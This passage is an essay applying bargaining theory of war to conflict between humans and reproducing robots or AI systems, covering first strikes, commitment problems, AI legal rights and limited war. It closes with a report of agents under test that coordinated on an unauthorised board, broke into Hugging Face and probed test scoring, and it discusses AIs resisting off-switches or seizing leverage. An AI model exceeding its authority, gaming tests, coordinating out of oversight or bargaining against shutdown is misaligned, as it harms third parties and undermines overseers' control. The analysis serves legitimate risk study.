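Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who formalized Omohundro's idea mathematically, imagine a universe divided into regions. An agent that does not care what happens in one region will drain that region's resources if it can use them elsewhere. But their model has no second party that plans and bargains. If someone lives in the region and will defend it, the agent stands to lose something by draining it and may do better by offering a deal.

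The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have shared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, summarises his two main answers. States may have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have reasons to misrepresent. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, which is called a commitment problem.

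Suppose humans and robots both want a territory worth 100. The robots would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The robots can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and the humans can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. These add up to only 80, because the two sides lose 20 by fighting. Any division that gives the robots between 50 and 70 therefore leaves both sides better off than war, even if they hate each other.

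Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI. In his version, side A wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. A will accept any share above *p*(1 − *d*), and B will let A have anything below 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The second number is always larger if war destroys anything at all, so there is always room for a deal. (The paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which would leave no room whenever A was the likelier winner.)

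A deal can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the robots think they have a 0.8 chance of winning and the humans think the robots have only a 0.5 chance. The robots will want at least 70, and the humans will offer at most 60. With these costs, no deal is acceptable to both sides if the robots rate their own chance more than 0.2 higher than the humans do.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate in any obvious way into its chance of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, might interpret the same evidence very differently, and would both be tempted to bluff. Some people may also assume that machines will always be docile. In the example, humans who felt certain of victory would offer the robots no more than 10.

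Robots would probably be easier to assess than software. A government can count factories, power stations and ore shipments, whereas a program might be running on computers it doesn't know about. But the government could tell little from the number of robots about how well they would fight, and an ordinary software update could change their fighting ability overnight.

### A reason to strike first

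Even if both sides agree exactly about their chances, growth in the robot population can start a war. Suppose they can divide the territory only once, some years from now, and the robots' chance of winning will have risen to 0.9 by then:

| | Robots' chance of winning | What robots expect from war | What humans expect from war | The most humans could get from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
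| After the robots have grown | 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

If humans wait, they can expect at most 20, because the robots will then be able to get 80 by fighting. If humans attack now, they can expect 30. So they do better by attacking, even though the robots haven't threatened anyone and may want only the territory. Butler and de Garis both imagined humans striking first for this kind of reason, while they still could.

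In this example, a first strike is worthwhile if the robots' chance of winning will rise by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, as a share of the prize. The chance rises by 0.3, and the losses come to 0.2. If each side lost 20 from fighting instead of 10, waiting could be better.

The faster the robots reproduce, the sooner the shift comes. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. Robots with a 0.6 chance are then 1.5 times as strong as the humans, and robots with a 0.9 chance are nine times as strong. To go from 0.6 to 0.9, the robots must become six times as strong, which takes about 2.6 doublings. If the humans' strength stays the same, this takes about two years and seven months when the robots' strength doubles every year, and more than 15 years when it doubles every six years. If the humans' strength grows just as fast, perhaps because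 they have obedient robots of their own, there is no shift and no reason to hurry.

Goldstein gives historical examples of similar fears. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to prevent Russia from becoming relatively stronger. Goldstein expects the problem to be worse with AI, because its abilities may improve suddenly and it may help to improve itself. A rapid shift also leaves the weakening side less time to find allies or reach an agreement. The stronger side may see an attack coming and strike first.

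In the example, the humans are more certain about the future than they would really be. If the robots might instead stop growing and stay at 0.6, and humans always got the best deal available, attacking would benefit humans only if the chance of the rise to 0.9 was above two-thirds. If the two sides always split the gains from avoiding war evenly, that threshold would fall to one-third. Doubts about whether the robots will keep multiplying therefore strengthen the case for waiting, although they don't rule out an attack.

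The assumption that the two sides divide the prize only once also matters. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational sides may be able to avoid war if power shifts continuously. Suppose the prize is an income that the two sides divide every month. The robots' position improves only slightly each month, so they can compensate by giving the humans a little more now. The humans may then never reach a moment when fighting is better than waiting another month, even though their share will eventually shrink. They would lose influence without a war, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

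### Could a machine make a promise that people believed?

A war that begins this way leaves both sides worse off than an agreement they could both identify beforehand. If the robots promised to leave the humans 40 for good, the humans would have 40 instead of the 30 they expect from war, and the robots would have 60 instead of 50. But once the robots could expect 80 from fighting, they would gain by breaking the promise. The humans know this, so they don't believe the promise.

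Machines may be able to commit themselves in ways that people can't. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI agents that restrict their own later choices and let other agents verify the restrictions. An agent might, for example, hand over its remaining decisions to a successor. The agents could learn about each other's commitments through a server they both trust. Two robot companies might avoid a war this way.

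Convincing people would be harder. Nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to be sure that it will keep a promise for 20 years. Robots that redesign themselves could also remove the restriction, unless they wanted to keep it. Gallow's finding that machines tend to preserve their desires offers some hope, because a machine that valued keeping its word would usually try to preserve that value. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

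Some agreements are hard to reach because carrying them out would shift power from one side to the other. In the 1967 war, Israel could not easily share the Golan Heights with its neighbours, since whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. Goldstein thinks off-switches and self-improvement would raise the same problem. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the robots, and people could then use it to demand more from them. Letting robots improve themselves even a little would strengthen them, so they could push for further concessions.

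Physical dependence could partly substitute for a promise by the robots not to attack. If the robots still need chips that only people make, they can't win a war and go on reproducing afterwards, however many of them there are, so their growth would frighten people less. But the arrangement is fragile, because it gives the robots a reason to build their own chip plant and gives people a reason to attack when they see construction begin.

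### Trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human-level AI systems to have goals that people don't want, which would put the systems in strategic competition with humans. They propose making peace more attractive by giving these systems legal economic rights, including the right to own property and make contracts. They argue for these rights on the basis of human safety, not the machines' welfare.

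A machine without rights has little to lose from conflict. People can take whatever it makes and switch it off when they like, so it gains nothing by leaving them in peace. A machine that can earn and keep money would have a stake in the existing order. In the 2024 version of their paper, Salib and Goldstein argue that economic rights would let humans and AIs make many small, mutually beneficial deals over a long period, and that the gains from this trade would far exceed those from war. They think economic ties would promote peace between humans and AIs for the same reasons that such ties promote it between countries.

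Trade might prevent the attack in the first-strike example, but it might have to be worth a lot to both sides. Suppose war would also cost each side 10 in lost trade, raising each side's total cost to 20. Humans can now expect only 20 from attacking immediately. If the humans wait, the robots will be able to expect 70 from war, so they could leave the humans as much as 30, and waiting may therefore be better. But if the two sides split the savings from peace evenly, the humans will get only 10 after the robots have grown, so attacking immediately is still better for them. For an even split to make waiting worthwhile, war would have to cost each side more than 30, so the trade would have to be worth more than 20 to each.

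Critics of this reasoning doubt that trade with people would be worth so much to a machine with vast ambitions. *Instrumental convergence*, an Alignment Forum entry, uses the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it could make 10^55 of them by expanding across space, but saw no way to make nearly as many while respecting other people's property, it would have no reason to consider lawful trade its best strategy. Salib and Goldstein's argument is better suited to AIs of roughly human ability, which could not just take what they wanted.

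Robots could gain from trading with people and still gain more from taking their land. Two parties can both benefit from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can specialise, but this assumes that each controls its own land and materials. If robots could earn 100 a year from some farmland and only 5 a year from trading with the people who live on it, they would gain by seizing the land if doing so cost less than 95 a year. The value of the trade may also fall over time, because people will have less to sell as robots learn to do the remaining human jobs.

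Rights could make the power shift worse. A robot network that can own property can save its earnings and buy mines, power stations and eventually a chip plant. Goldstein also recommends limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but the two policies conflict unless the law restricts what the robots may buy.

He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, since democracies rarely go to war with one another. Reproduction makes this much riskier with robots than with a fixed population of AIs. If a million robots could vote and their numbers doubled every year, they would outnumber today's human population within 14 years. Giving votes only to the original million would avoid this, but their descendants might then have a grievance.

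Denying machines all rights would not necessarily be safer. Goldstein warns that people might treat capable AIs much as a dominant ethnic group treats one it has subjugated, and such treatment is a well-known cause of civil war. Limited rights to earn and keep money might reduce that danger without giving robots control of the industries that determine who is stronger, but nobody has tested this with machines that have their own goals.

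### Who would be on each side?

The bargaining example treats "humans" and "robots" as two parties, each able to make a decision and stick to it. Real robots belong to companies in different countries. If the United States bombed a robot factory in China, it would be attacking China, whatever the robots wanted. Governments might therefore face the first-strike problem with one another long before they faced it with machines. The LessWrong post on Fearon similarly predicts a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has finished building a superintelligence, because rivals could not trust the winner to stick to an agreement.

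Humans might also fight on both sides. Owners would defend valuable robots, and people whose livelihoods depended on the machines might join them. Goldstein points out that politicians could make robots a scapegoat for lost jobs. Some scholars think Argentina's government started the Falklands war in 1982 to distract people from problems at home. An attack on robots could begin for similar reasons, even if no one had calculated how strong the machines would be in ten years.

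The robots might be no more united than humans. Their makers would give them different designs and tasks, and a mining robot has no obvious reason to side with a hospital robot against its owner. Goldstein replies that AIs could coordinate without a government of their own. They might start with joint strikes at the companies that use them, then pool money to pay for shared research or protection. They might also fight a civil war inside a weak state, as small and poorly coordinated groups of people often have. He suggests making AI systems that think differently, so that they would find it harder to act together. This conflicts with using identical, checked copies to prevent robots from evolving, so designers would have to decide which danger worried them more.

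The theory also stops being useful when one side becomes overwhelmingly strong. Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. People don't negotiate with ants before building on an anthill, because the ants can't do them any harm worth avoiding. If a robot population kept doubling without resistance, it might eventually be that much stronger than humans. Humans could then suffer a great deal without anything that could be called a war.

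### Keeping a war small

Goldstein worries that a war between humans and AI would be unusually hard to limit. He illustrates this with a game. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice for a side only if it thinks its opponent will probably do the same.

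Human enemies have often limited their wars by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. Such limits work best when each side has something similar to protect. Each may spare the other's cities because it wants its own to survive. An AI may have no civilians or cities, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Its data centres might also be in human cities, where people couldn't attack them without killing people living nearby.

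Robots fit this picture less well than software does, because they have bodies and a network that reproduces needs mines, power stations and factories in particular places. Each side could agree to leave the other's power stations alone, and a river or a fence could mark a border. Goldstein suggests that giving AI systems bodies and a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, might make limits easier to agree on. The reproducing robots of the singularity argument would already have bodies and factories. But a secure territory full of factories would also be the ideal place for their population to keep doubling, and that growth might provoke a first strike.

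### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest real event so far involved software agents, not robots. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

An investigation METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

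The incident is good evidence that AI agents can go far beyond their authority in pursuit of an ordinary goal. They apparently sought access to another company's computers because it was useful for understanding the test. On METR's reading, they didn't need to want power or hate anyone to do this. This is a small example of what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, and it is a reason not to treat a model's polite refusal in conversation as proof that it will respect limits at work. The incident also shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate without a government or any formal plan from their makers.

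But the setting made an attack more likely than it would be in most jobs. The agents were being tested on their ability to break into computers, and they chose the wrong target. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent that schedules deliveries or runs a warehouse would do something similar. The agents also didn't act as a single side, since about 500 of them did not join in.

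The attack provides almost no evidence about reproduction, because the agents ran on computers that people had built and powered, and breaking into Hugging Face gave them no way to make more. It isn't evidence of an approaching war either. METR did not conclude that the agents were fighting for survival or territory, and OpenAI was able to pause some of its training for two weeks afterwards. Under Goldstein's theory, it would be more worrying if agents seized something people needed and offered to return it in exchange for more computing power or a promise not to switch them off.
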